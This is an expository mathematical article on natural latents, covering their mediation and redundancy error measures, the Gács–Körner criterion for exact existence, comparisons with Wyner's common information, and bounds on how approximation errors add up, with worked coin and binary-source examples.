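# When natural latents exist and how their approximation errors scale

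## What is a natural latent, and how is its error measured?

In probability and information theory, a natural latent is a random variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between two or more other variables, and whose value can be recovered from any one of them alone. The usual physical example is the temperature of a gas. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium are practically independent once the temperature is known, and a thermometer in either portion gives the same reading. Real variables seldom meet the two conditions exactly, so most of the mathematics concerns approximation. This requires a measure of how far a variable is from meeting the conditions, and theorems about how that error grows from one step of an argument to the next.

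John Wentworth and David Lorell set out the idea of a natural latent in *Natural Latents: The Math*, a post from the end of 2023. They wanted to translate between agents that make the same predictions about the same data but use different internal variables to do so. The agents could be two people, or an old scientific theory and its successor. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude that one agent can guarantee that her variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, only if her variable is a natural latent.

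In the 1970s, information theorists defined what two variables share in two ways. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates each with an example. In the first, two cameras at a road junction classify the same objects under different label sets. They share the finest classification that can be worked out from either camera's labels alone. Peter Gács and János Körner formalized this sense of sharing in 1973. In the second example, two microphones record one speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but the recordings are independent given the voice, so the voice is what they share. Aaron Wyner formalized this sense in 1975. A natural latent has to be shared in both senses at once.

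### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Four quantities carry the whole subject. All logarithms below are to base 2, so the unit is the bit.

The entropy of a discrete variable, H(X) = −Σ P[x] log P[x], is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives this formula by counting the likely messages of N letters, each drawn independently from X. For large N, there are roughly 2^(N·H(X)) of them.

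The conditional entropy H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify X once Y is known. It is zero exactly when Y determines X.

The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is symmetric in X and Y. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z) measures the same reduction when Z is already known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z.

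The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same values:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P[x] log (P[x] / Q[x]).

The divergence D from P to Q measures how poorly Q approximates P. In Witten's account, someone who believes Q while the data follow P will, after N observations, assign what has happened a probability of about 2^(−N·D). The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree. Witten also shows that the divergence from the true joint distribution P[X,Y] to the product P[X]P[Y], which ignores any correlation, equals I(X;Y). The error measures for natural latents are conditional versions of that identity.

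*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives a small example. X and Y each take ten values. Both fall in the same block, either the lower five values or the upper five, with equal probability, and all pairs within a block are equally likely. Uncertainty about Y is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits before seeing X and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits afterwards. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, which identifies the block.

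### Latents, mediation and redundancy

We start with two observables, X and Y, and their joint distribution P[X,Y]. A latent is any additional variable Λ defined by a conditional distribution P[Λ|X,Y]. Together, these two distributions determine the joint distribution of all three variables, so nothing else about Λ needs to be specified. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a June 2024 post, gives this definition and notes that people usually picture Λ as a hidden generator of the data, though the mathematics does not require it. Λ can also be a function of the observables, a noisy function of them, or pure noise.

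*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, from July 2024, uses a biased die rolled 2,000 times as its running example. X is the first 1,000 rolls, Y is the second 1,000, and Λ is the unknown bias. As a latent, the bias is the rule that assigns each possible record of all 2,000 rolls a posterior distribution over the bias.

*Mediation* is the condition that the observables are independent given the latent. The die meets it exactly because, once you know the bias, the first thousand rolls give you no more information about the second thousand.

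*Redundancy* is the condition that each observable alone gives as much information about the latent as both together. The die approximately satisfies this condition because one batch already gives a good estimate of the bias, and adding the other improves it only slightly.

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* explains that by mediation the latent carries all the information that X and Y share, and by redundancy it carries only that information. A latent that satisfies redundancy is called a *redund*, whether or not it also satisfies mediation.

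With more than two observables, redundancy can be weak or strong. Weak redundancy requires that removing any one observable loses no information about the latent. Strong redundancy requires that each observable alone contains as much information about the latent as the full set. The two conditions are the same when there are only two observables, which is one reason to group 2,000 rolls into two batches.

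Using the observed frequencies over all 2,000 rolls as the latent, instead of the bias, breaks redundancy, even though they seem like a better summary of the die. Someone who has the first batch and the overall frequencies can subtract to find the exact counts in the second batch, which the first batch alone would not reveal. Mediation also fails, because given the overall frequencies, each batch's counts determine the other's. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same point about leaving out a single roll, and concludes that the small uncertainty left in the bias matters. The low-order digits of the observed frequencies contain a lot of information about particular rolls, unlike those of the bias.

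### Why the error of a diagram is a mutual information

Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show how to factor a joint distribution. The mediation diagram has arrows from Λ to X and from Λ to Y, which gives the factorization P[Λ]P[X|Λ]P[Y|Λ]. Redundancy has two diagrams. The first has arrows from X to Y and from X to Λ, which gives P[X]P[Y|X]P[Λ|X], and the second swaps X and Y. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the factored one.

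For mediation, the factor P[Λ] cancels and leaves

D( P[X,Y,Λ] ‖ P[Λ]P[X|Λ]P[Y|Λ] ) = E log ( P[X,Y|Λ] / (P[X|Λ]P[Y|Λ]) ) = I(X;Y|Λ),

where E denotes the average over the true distribution. This is Witten's identity applied separately at each value of Λ and then averaged. For redundancy, write the true distribution as P[X]P[Y|X]P[Λ|X,Y]. The first two factors cancel:

D( P[X,Y,Λ] ‖ P[X]P[Y|X]P[Λ|X] ) = E log ( P[Λ|X,Y] / P[Λ|X] ) = H(Λ|X) − H(Λ|X,Y) = I(Λ;Y|X).

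So the diagrams and the mutual informations are two notations for the same numbers, and the choice between them matters only for proofs. Diagrams make it easy to chain many factorisations together, while entropy algebra tends to give shorter proofs. For example, *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* uses it to reprove one of Wentworth and Lorell's main theorems in a few lines.

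A third diagram, Λ ← X → Λ, contains Λ twice. It requires Λ to be independent of itself given X, which is possible only if X determines Λ. We compute the error by treating the two occurrences of Λ as separate variables that are always equal. The true probability of a triple (x, λ, λ) is P[x,λ] and the factored probability is P[x]P[λ|x]², so their ratio is 1/P[λ|x]. The average of the logarithm of this ratio is H(Λ|X). Wentworth and Lorell thus measure the error in "X approximately determines Λ" by the average number of bits needed to specify Λ given X.

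### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

There are accordingly two definitions of a natural latent, with the same mediation condition and different redundancy conditions.

| | Mediation error | Redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic natural latent | I(X;Y given Λ) | I(Λ;Y given X) and I(Λ;X given Y) |
| Deterministic natural latent | I(X;Y given Λ) | H(Λ given X) and H(Λ given Y) |

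A natural latent is exact if all three errors are zero, and approximate if they are below a stated bound. The total error is the sum of the three, though some authors instead bound the largest of them by ε. The two conventions differ by at most a factor of three, which matters when comparing the constants in two theorems but not when asking only whether errors stay proportional.

Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger. The proof is a single line:

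I(Λ;Y|X) = H(Λ|X) − H(Λ|X,Y) ≤ H(Λ|X),

because the entropy of a discrete variable is never negative. Exchanging X and Y gives the other redundancy condition, and the mediation condition is common to both definitions. Wentworth and Lorell use this inequality inside a lemma that lets them attach an extra copy of a nearly determined variable to any diagram.

The deterministic redundancy error exceeds the stochastic one by exactly H(Λ|X,Y), the randomness that remains in Λ given both observables. If Λ is a function of X and Y, that term is zero and the two errors are equal.

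The converse fails for a given latent, and it fails as badly as one likes. Let N be a variable independent of X, Y and Λ together, and replace Λ by the pair (Λ,N). Knowing N changes nothing about how X and Y depend on each other, so I(X;Y|Λ,N) = I(X;Y|Λ). For redundancy, the chain rule gives

I(Λ,N;Y|X) = I(Λ;Y|X) + I(N;Y|X,Λ) = I(Λ;Y|X),

since N has no bearing on Y. All the stochastic errors stay where they were. But H(Λ,N|X) = H(Λ|X) + H(N), so both deterministic redundancy errors rise by the whole entropy of the noise. A roll of an unrelated fair die adds log 6 ≈ 2.58 bits to each. *Natural Latents: The Math* also offers the pair made of a coin's bias and the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033, which is as good a stochastic natural latent for tosses of that coin as the bias alone.

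Appended noise isn't a problem for the theory, because one can remove it. A harder question is whether a good stochastic natural latent always implies that some deterministic one exists, perhaps a quite different variable. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (August 2026), Lorell announced a proof for two finite observables, comparing total errors up to a constant factor.

### Thirty-two coins

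An example shows why the question is not trivial. Suppose there are 32 coins, each with a five-bit label from 00000 to 11111. The probability of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for coin 00000 to 1 for coin 11111. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it 200 times and records the number of heads, X, then tosses the same coin another 200 times and records the number of heads, Y. Let Λ be the drawn coin's label.

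Mediation holds exactly because the label fixes the bias. For a coin near the middle of the range, the observed proportion of heads in 200 tosses has a standard deviation of about 0.035, while neighbouring coins differ in bias by 1/31, or about 0.032. One batch therefore narrows the label down to a handful of neighbours, but not to a single coin. Using a normal approximation to the binomial and averaging over all the coins gives H(Λ|X) ≈ 1.7 bits, out of the 5 bits in the label.

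The stochastic redundancy error is much smaller, about 0.45 bits on average. Adding the second batch doubles the data, which narrows the posterior distribution by a factor of √2 and so removes about half a bit of entropy. The average is slightly lower because one batch nearly identifies coins at the extreme ends of the range. Most of the 1.7 bits of entropy left after one batch remain after two, and this remainder is H(Λ|X,Y), the difference between the errors under the two definitions.

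The latent can instead be just the first bit of the label, which records whether the coin favours tails or heads. One batch reveals this bit unless the coin is nearly fair, and the same approximation puts the remaining entropy at about 0.09 bits. Mediation is worse, however, because coins with the same first bit can behave very differently, as 00000 and 01111 do. Within each half of the range, X therefore still gives a good deal of information about Y. The approximate errors, in bits, are as follows, with the constant latent, which always takes the same value, for comparison.

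| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error, per batch | Deterministic redundancy error, per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole label | 0 | 0.45 | 1.7 |
| First bit | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Constant | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |

The whole label is therefore a fair stochastic natural latent but a poor deterministic one. Its first bit is nearly a function of either batch, but it leaves about two-thirds of the 2.9 bits of mutual information unexplained. Keeping two, three or four bits lowers the mediation error with each added bit, but raises the entropy of the latent given a single batch. A proof that deterministic latents always suffice would have to show that some compromise between these errors, whether or not it comes from truncating the label, keeps the total error comparable to that of the stochastic latent.

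The effect of batch length on the errors depends on the set of possible biases. If the coin is one of 32, a million tosses per batch would let either batch identify it almost with certainty, and every error of the whole label would nearly vanish. If the bias can take any value between 0 and 1, doubling the data always removes about half a bit of uncertainty about it, however long the batches already are, so the stochastic redundancy error settles near 0.5 bits. For a six-sided die, which has five free parameters, it settles near 2.5 bits. The deterministic error is infinite in these cases because an exact real-valued bias has infinite entropy. Rounding the bias reduces the redundancy errors but introduces a mediation error, which is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* qualifies its claims about the die with the phrase "to reasonable precision". Each doubling of batch length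 also adds about half a bit per parameter to the information the batches share, so the stochastic redundancy error becomes small as a fraction of I(X;Y) even where it never becomes small in bits.

### A test case with one bit on each side

The doubly symmetric binary source is a much smaller example than a long batch of tosses. X is a fair bit, and Y is a copy of X that noise flips with probability q, independently of X. The joint distribution puts (1−q)/2 on each of the two outcomes where X and Y agree and q/2 on each of the two where they differ. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, treat it as one of the few sources for which Wyner's measure of common information has a closed form. It recurs in work on natural latents because one can compute almost everything about it by hand.

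The entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability q is h(q) = −q log q − (1−q) log(1−q). The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is then h(q), and the mutual information I(X;Y) is 1 − h(q). At q = 0.11 both are about 0.5 bits, so knowing X removes about half of the uncertainty about Y.

Two very simple latents have equal total errors at that value of q. The constant latent has no redundancy error, so its total error is its mediation error, I(X;Y) ≈ 0.5. The copy latent, Λ = X, has no mediation error, because X has no remaining uncertainty once Λ is known. X determines Λ but Y does not, so its total error is its redundancy error, H(X|Y) ≈ 0.5. Both latents are functions of the observables, so these totals hold under either definition. The copy latent has the lower total error for smaller q, and the constant latent does for larger q.

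Two single tosses of a coin with a uniformly distributed bias form a source of this kind, with q = 1/3. *Natural Latents: The Math* cites two tosses of a coin of unknown bias as a case with no good natural latent, because one toss gives too little information about the bias. This holds for the bias itself, which mediates exactly but has two redundancy errors that total 0.39 bits, nearly five times the 0.08 bits of information the tosses share. The constant latent, however, has a total error of only 0.08 bits. A small absolute error can therefore mean only that the variables share little information.

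Yu and Tan also describe the source using a hidden fair bit W. This latent is not a function of the observables. X and Y each equal W, flipped independently with probability a = (1 − √(1−2q))/2, which is about 0.058 at q = 0.11. When X and Y agree, W almost always equals their common value, and when they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. W mediates exactly. Its stochastic redundancy errors are about 0.18 bits each, and their total of 0.36 bits is lower than the total error of either the constant latent or the copy. Under the deterministic definition, each redundancy error is h(a) ≈ 0.32 bits, and the total of 0.64 bits is higher than for either of those latents.

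## When does an exact natural latent exist?

At q = 0.11, every latent tried above on the doubly symmetric binary source had a total error of at least 0.36 bits. Some joint distributions allow a total error of exactly zero. One can recognise them without searching through candidate latents, just by checking which cells in the table of probabilities P[x,y] are zero and whether the remaining cells factorise.

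### What an exact redund can contain

Let X and Y take finitely many values, each with positive probability. Consider the bipartite graph that has one point for each value of X and one for each value of Y, with a line joining x to y whenever P[x,y] > 0. Two points are in the same connected component if a path of lines links them. Let J be the label of the component containing the observed pair. Either X alone or Y alone is enough to determine J.

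Now let Λ be any exact redund. Since I(Λ;Y|X) = 0, adding y to x does not change the distribution of Λ, and since I(Λ;X|Y) = 0, adding x to y does not change it either. Therefore

P[λ|x] = P[λ|x,y] = P[λ|y] whenever P[x,y] > 0.

The two ends of every line thus carry the same distribution over Λ. Following the lines from point to point, we find the same distribution throughout the component. Once J is known, X and Y give no further information about Λ, so

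I(Λ;X,Y) = I(Λ;J) ≤ H(J).

An exact redund Λ is therefore a noisy version of the component label, drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the component. If the graph has only one component, Λ is independent of both observables.

*On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, which Ahlswede and Körner wrote in 1974 and published in 2006, uses this argument to show that no exact redund carries more than H(J) bits about the observables. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* repeats the argument for natural latents. The case of a single component also matters in the study of conditional independence. Under the "intersection" rule, if Λ is independent of X given Y and of Y given X, then Λ is independent of the pair (X,Y). The usual sufficient condition for this rule is that every cell is positive. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of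 conditional independence* (2025) gives a weaker sufficient condition, that the graph is connected, and names it the Gács–Körner criterion.

### The criterion

A natural latent must also mediate. For an exact redund, the mediation error splits into two parts:

I(X;Y|Λ) = H(J|Λ) + I(X;Y|J,Λ) = H(J|Λ) + I(X;Y|J).

The first step holds because X and Y each determine J, so any uncertainty about J that remains given Λ is information they still share. The second holds because Λ adds nothing about X and Y once J is known. Neither term can be negative, so Λ mediates exactly only if both terms, including I(X;Y|J), are zero.

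Conversely, if I(X;Y|J) = 0, then J is a natural latent, because H(J|X) and H(J|Y) are always zero. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if X and Y are independent within every component of the graph.

If any exact stochastic natural latent exists, the component label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent. H(J|Λ) must also be zero, so every exact natural latent determines the label. Anything else in the latent is noise, which may depend on the label (a die roll in one component, a coin toss in another) but is independent of the data given the label.

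The criterion holds when every two rows of the table are either proportional or never positive in the same column. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) gives an equivalent test. If we merge all values of X that lead to the same conditional distribution of Y, the criterion holds when Y determines the merged variable.

In the cryptographic setting, Alice and Bob want to generate X and Y from a given joint distribution, with Alice holding X and Bob holding Y. They can exchange messages freely, but neither may learn more about the other's value than their own value implies. Both follow the rules and have unlimited computing power. They can do this to any desired accuracy exactly when the distribution meets the criterion. In that case, they draw the component label openly, and each then privately draws a value from within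 that component.

### A table with two blocks

Here is a distribution with four values on each side.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The graph has two components, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Within each block the rows are proportional, so X and Y are independent there. For example, given either x₁ or x₂, Y is y₁ or y₂ with equal probability. The block label is therefore an exact natural latent. Its entropy is h(0.4) ≈ 0.971 bits, which equals I(X;Y).

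Two blocks do not guarantee an exact natural latent, because X and Y must also be independent within each block. Suppose the upper block held 0.2 in three cells and zero in the fourth. It would still be a single component, but x₂ would rule out one of the block's two values of Y, so X and Y would be dependent inside it. Given the label, about 0.15 bits of mutual information would remain, so no exact natural latent would exist.

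Suppose we move a probability of 0.001 from cell (x₂,y₂) to cell (x₂,y₃) in the original table. This adds a line joining the two components, so the graph is connected and J is constant. Rows x₁ and x₂ are both positive in the first column but no longer proportional, so there is now no exact natural latent. Every exact redund is pure noise, and its mediation error equals the full mutual information. The mutual information itself falls only slightly, from 0.971 to 0.963 bits.

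The old block label is still almost as good as before. It is upper when X is x₁ or x₂ and lower when X is x₃ or x₄, so X determines it exactly. Y also determines it, except at y₃. The uncertainty there produces a redundancy error of about 0.010 bits. The mediation error is about 0.002 bits, and the total error is roughly 0.011 bits.

*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2015) gives a symmetric example, again with two 2×2 blocks, in which the amount of leakage can vary. Each of the eight cells inside the blocks has probability (1−δ)/8, and each of the eight cells outside has δ/8, so δ is the total probability outside the blocks. The label carries 1 bit at δ = 0, but for any positive δ the graph is connected and the label carries no information.

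The mutual information in this example is 1 − h(δ), which falls smoothly from 1 as δ increases from 0. If we take the block of X as the latent, mediation stays exact, and the only error is the uncertainty about that block given Y, which is h(δ). This is 0.011 bits at δ = 0.001 and 0.00002 bits at δ = 0.000001. The error goes to zero as δ does, but more slowly than δ itself, because h(δ) behaves like δ log(1/δ) for small δ.

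### The Gács–Körner common part

The component label J is the Gács–Körner common part of X and Y, which is the highest-entropy variable that one can compute exactly from either observable alone, like the classification that the two cameras share. If f(X) = g(Y) with certainty, the shared value cannot change along any line of the graph. It is therefore constant within each component, which makes it a function of J, so its entropy cannot exceed J's. J can also be computed from either observable, so it has the highest entropy of all such variables.

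Gács and Körner's theorem also covers long runs of observations. Suppose one observer sees a long run of independent draws of X and another sees the matching draws of Y. Each computes a string, and the strings need only agree with a probability that approaches 1 as the run grows. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* proves that the most they can extract is still H(J) bits per draw, the same as if the strings always had to match. For example, if X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy that noise flips one time in a thousand, the observers share nearly a full bit of mutual information per toss but cannot agree on a common string at any positive rate.

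H(J) is often zero, because any joint probability table without zeros has a single component, which makes J constant. Gács and Körner titled their paper "Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information", and Karakasis and Saad write that H(J) is zero for most distributions of practical interest. In one of Karakasis and Saad's examples, A, B and C are independent fair bits, X is 1 exactly when A and B are both 1, and Y is 1 exactly when A and C are both 1. X and Y are dependent only through A, but all four cells of their joint table are positive, so J is constant.

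Hans Witsenhausen's test also covers continuous variables. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. Under mild conditions, a non-constant common part exists exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the maximal correlation is |ρ|, so the common part is constant unless one variable determines the other. At ρ = 0.999, such a pair shares about 4.5 bits of mutual information, but an exact redund can contain none of it.

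The common part depends only on which cells are zero, and Wyner took that as evidence that Gács and Körner had the wrong notion of common information. Ahlswede and Körner replied that Wyner's measure could not be called common information either, because it can exceed the mutual information. They thought it meaningless to ask which notion was right, since the answer depends on who encodes what for whom. In the theory of natural latents, the common part is the best possible exact redund, and Wyner's variable is the best possible exact mediator.

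### The binary source, and what survives approximation

In the doubly symmetric binary source with q strictly between 0 and 1/2, all four cells are positive and X and Y are dependent, so no exact natural latent exists by the criterion. At q = 0, the two bits are equal and either one is an exact natural latent. At q = 1/2, they are independent and the constant latent is exact.

Between these ends, it makes a great difference which condition we hold exact. If we insist on exact redundancy, the lowest possible mediation error is I(X;Y) − H(J), which for this source is 1 − h(q). If we insist on exact mediation instead, the chain rule gives

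I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(X;Y).

The stochastic redundancy errors therefore sum to at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. Wyner showed that the hidden bit W from the previous section attains this minimum, so its total error of 0.36 bits at q = 0.11 is the lowest possible for any exact mediator. In general the minimum is 2h(q) − 2h(a), where a is the probability that X differs from W, which is the same for Y.

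| q | Lowest total error with exact redundancy | Lowest total error with exact mediation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The jump near q = 0 appears only in the middle column. Wang and colleagues prove that Wyner's common information changes continuously with the joint distribution, whereas H(J) does not. Exact redundancy thus makes exact natural latents fragile, because it requires P[λ|x] = P[λ|y] for rare pairs of values (x, y) as well as common ones.

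One can also allow errors in all three conditions and minimise their total, I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(X;Y|Λ), over all latents. Banerjee defines this minimum and remarks that it appears much harder to compute than the common part. Csirmaz (2023) notes in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* that Λ never needs more than |X||Y| + 3 values, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of values X and Y can take. The best latent can therefore be found by minimising a continuous function over a closed and bounded set, so some latent attains the minimum, and the minimum changes continuously with the table.

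It follows that a fixed distribution without an exact natural latent cannot have approximate ones with errors as small as one likes. Its minimum total error is some definite positive number. Csirmaz obtains lower bounds on that number from an inequality of Makarychev and colleagues, which holds for every latent Λ and any two auxiliary variables U and V:

total stochastic error ≥ I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|U) − I(X;Y|V) − I(U;V).

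A single pair U, V that makes the right-hand side positive therefore rules out an exact natural latent. With U = X and V = Y, the right-hand side is zero. Csirmaz's proof starts from this choice and, with a small probability, merges one value into another in U and V at the same time. Whenever the criterion fails, a suitable choice of values makes the right-hand side positive. For the binary source at q = 0.11, the best merging probability gives a lower bound of only about 0.005 bits, and the true minimum lies between that and 0.36 bits.

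For real data, then, it is more useful to ask how small the errors can be. We can learn little about this from the exact criterion, as the example of the 32 coins shows. A coin with a bias of 1/31 can produce any number of heads from 0 to 200 in either batch, so every cell of the table is positive and the common part is constant. The coin's label is still a fair approximate natural latent.

The same example shows why the proof for the exact case fails once small errors are allowed. One batch could have 20 heads and the other 180, so an exact redund must have the same distribution given either count. An approximate redund can have very different distributions given those counts, because the pair is so rare that the mismatch adds almost nothing to the average error. For common pairs, such as 100 and 105, the two distributions must be close but not equal. A chain of such pairs leads from 20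 heads to 180, and the small differences along it add up to a complete change of belief about the coin. The latent's distribution can therefore vary within a connected component. Deleting the lines for rare pairs first does not repair the proof, because the differences accumulate along the lines for common pairs.

*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* says that the exact proof "does not easily generalize", and offers its reward for an approximate version of the common part, meaning a redund that contains nearly everything any other redund does. The step from stochastic to deterministic latents also needs an argument that does not rely on the graph.

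## What does an approximate natural latent guarantee, and how do the errors add up?

Between exact latents, the component label settles every comparison. Small errors make the label useless, but one comparison between latents survives them, and its errors simply add. Let Λ be a latent that approximately mediates between X and Y, and let Λ′ be a latent that each observable approximately determines. Then

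H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ′|X) + H(Λ′|Y).

An approximate mediator approximately determines any approximate deterministic redund. Wentworth and Lorell call this theorem "Mediator Determines Redund". Their intuition is that information can pass between X and Y only through Λ, so any information found in both must have passed through Λ.

### The derivation

The proof needs only two facts: conditional mutual information is never negative, and extra conditioning never increases entropy. First, we split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X resolves and the part that it does not:

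H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|X,Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|X).

Next, the pair (Λ′,Y) carries at least as much information about X as Λ′ does alone, so by the chain rule

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,Y;X|Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ′;X|Y,Λ).

Finally, X cannot tell us more about Λ′ than remains unknown once we have Y:

I(Λ′;X|Y,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|Y,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|Y).

Substituting the third line into the second, and the second into the first, gives the inequality.

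The proof with diagrams is just as short and uses the lemma about attaching copies, which Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. We start from the mediation diagram X ← Λ → Y. We attach one copy of Λ′ to X, which adds H(Λ′|X) to the error, and another to Y, which adds H(Λ′|Y). Dropping X and Y cannot increase the error, and it leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ).

None of the three coefficients can be smaller than 1. If X and Y are the same fair bit, Λ is constant and Λ′ = X, then the left side and the mediation error are both 1 bit, and both redundancy errors are zero. If Λ = Y and Λ′ = X in the doubly symmetric binary source, then the left side and the only nonzero term on the right both equal H(X|Y).

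In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, the bound is larger than the true value. Someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000, with a uniform prior on its bias. Λ is the bias and Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Mediation is exact and the first batch determines the median, so the only error is the uncertainty about the median given the second batch, which they compute as 0.058 bits. They state the theorem with a single ε_red that bounds both redundancy errors, so the bound on H(Λ′|Λ) is ε_med + 2ε_red, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately, as the inequality above does, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, a step they leave as an exercise. A normal approximation gives a true value of about 0.041 bits.

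### Smallest mediator, largest redund, and near-uniqueness

Now let Λ be a deterministic natural latent, so that it can play either part in the inequality.

An approximate natural latent Λ is approximately minimal among mediators and approximately maximal among deterministic redunds. Every mediator M satisfies H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y), so every good mediator nearly determines Λ. The same inequality, with Λ as the mediator, shows that Λ nearly determines every good deterministic redund. Of Λ's own errors, only the redundancy errors affect minimality and only the mediation error affects maximality. The inequality does not settle whether a smallest mediator or a largest redund exists when no natural latent does.

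Minimality also has a converse. X and Y are themselves exact mediators, so if every exact mediator determines Λ to within g bits, then H(Λ|X) ≤ g and H(Λ|Y) ≤ g. In the other direction, if both redundancy errors are at most ε, then every exact mediator determines Λ to within 2ε bits. The redundancy condition and the guarantee of translation from any exact mediator are therefore equivalent up to a factor of two. We must still require separately that Λ mediates, because a constant Λ satisfies both conditions whether or not it mediates.

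Two deterministic natural latents over the same observables nearly determine each other. If all of their errors are at most ε, then H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 3ε and H(Λ|Λ′) ≤ 3ε.

The 3ε bound is attainable. Let S, P, Q and R be independent variables, where P, Q and R each have entropy ε, and let X = (S,P,Q) and Y = (S,P,R). The latent S omits P, which X and Y share, so its mediation error is ε. Its redundancy errors are zero. The latent (S,P,Q,R) mediates exactly, but X lacks R and Y lacks Q, so each of its redundancy errors is ε. Given S, exactly 3ε bits of (S,P,Q,R) remain unknown.

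### Chains of translations

For any three variables, H(C|A) ≤ H(B|A) + H(C|B), because describing both B and C given A takes at least as many bits as describing C alone. So in a chain of latents, the conditional entropy of the last given the first is at most the sum of the conditional entropies across the links. Suppose the first and second latents are both natural over one pair of observables, the second and third over another pair, and so on, with every error at most ε. Each link adds at most 3ε, so k links add at most 3kε. At ε = 0.01 bits, the bound for ten links is 0.3 bits. If all the latents are natural over the same pair, comparing the first and last directly gives a better bound of 3ε, however long the chain is.

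Error bounds grow much faster when an argument uses each conclusion as the hypothesis of the next step. Suppose Λ has mediation error m and redundancy errors of at most r, and that Λ and another variable Γ determine each other to within δ. By the same entropy algebra, Γ has redundancy errors of at most r + δ and a mediation error of at most m + 2δ. With m = r = ε and δ = 3ε, these bounds are 4ε and 7ε. If we know only these bounds about two latents, we can conclude only that they determine each other to within 7ε + 4ε + 4ε = 15ε. Another round gives 75ε, and each further round multiplies the bound by five. This factor comes from chaining the bounds rather than from the variables themselves, so it is better to keep working from the original errors.

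### The stochastic version

If Λ′ is only a stochastic redund, the three conditions no longer suffice. Let X, Y and Λ be independent fair bits, and let Λ′ be 1 exactly when Λ and X differ. X and Y are independent given Λ, so mediation is exact. Λ′ is independent of the observables X and Y, so both of its stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X, so given Λ, Λ′ carries a full bit about the observables even though every error is zero.

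In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell exclude such cases with a third assumption, that Λ and Λ′ are independent given the observables. The argument above, with mutual informations in place of the entropies, then yields

I(Λ′;X,Y|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ′;Y|X) + I(Λ′;X|Y).

If the third assumption holds only approximately, the right side grows by at most 2·I(Λ;Λ′|X,Y).

The conclusion is weaker than before. Given Λ, Λ′ provides almost no further information about the observables, but H(Λ′|Λ) is not bounded, because either latent may contain private noise. Two stochastic natural latents therefore carry nearly the same information about X and Y, but neither need be close to a function of the other.

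In the 32-coin example, let Λ be the label of the drawn coin, and let Λ′ be a label redrawn at random from the posterior distribution given both batches. Λ′ has the same errors as Λ, with redundancy errors per batch of 0.45 bits (stochastic) and 1.7 bits (deterministic). Λ′ carries roughly 3.75 bits about the tosses, and by the stochastic theorem at most 0.9 of them are missing from Λ. The deterministic inequality gives H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 3.4 bits, which is a weak bound for a five-bit label. The true values are about half of these bounds, with roughly 0.45 bits missing and H(Λ′|Λ) roughly 1.7 bits, because the spread of a label redrawn from 400 tosses around the true label is about the same as the uncertainty left after 200 tosses.

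The third assumption is also awkward to interpret. Two agents, Alice and Bob, can agree on the distribution of X and Y, and each can define a latent by its distribution given X and Y, but this may not fully determine how the two latents are related. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the assumption in a March 2025 version of their paper, in a digression on "that pesky independent latents condition". Alice can always satisfy it by redrawing her latent with fresh random bits, but the guarantee then applies to the redrawn copy, not the original. If her latent is a function of the observables, the condition holds automatically.

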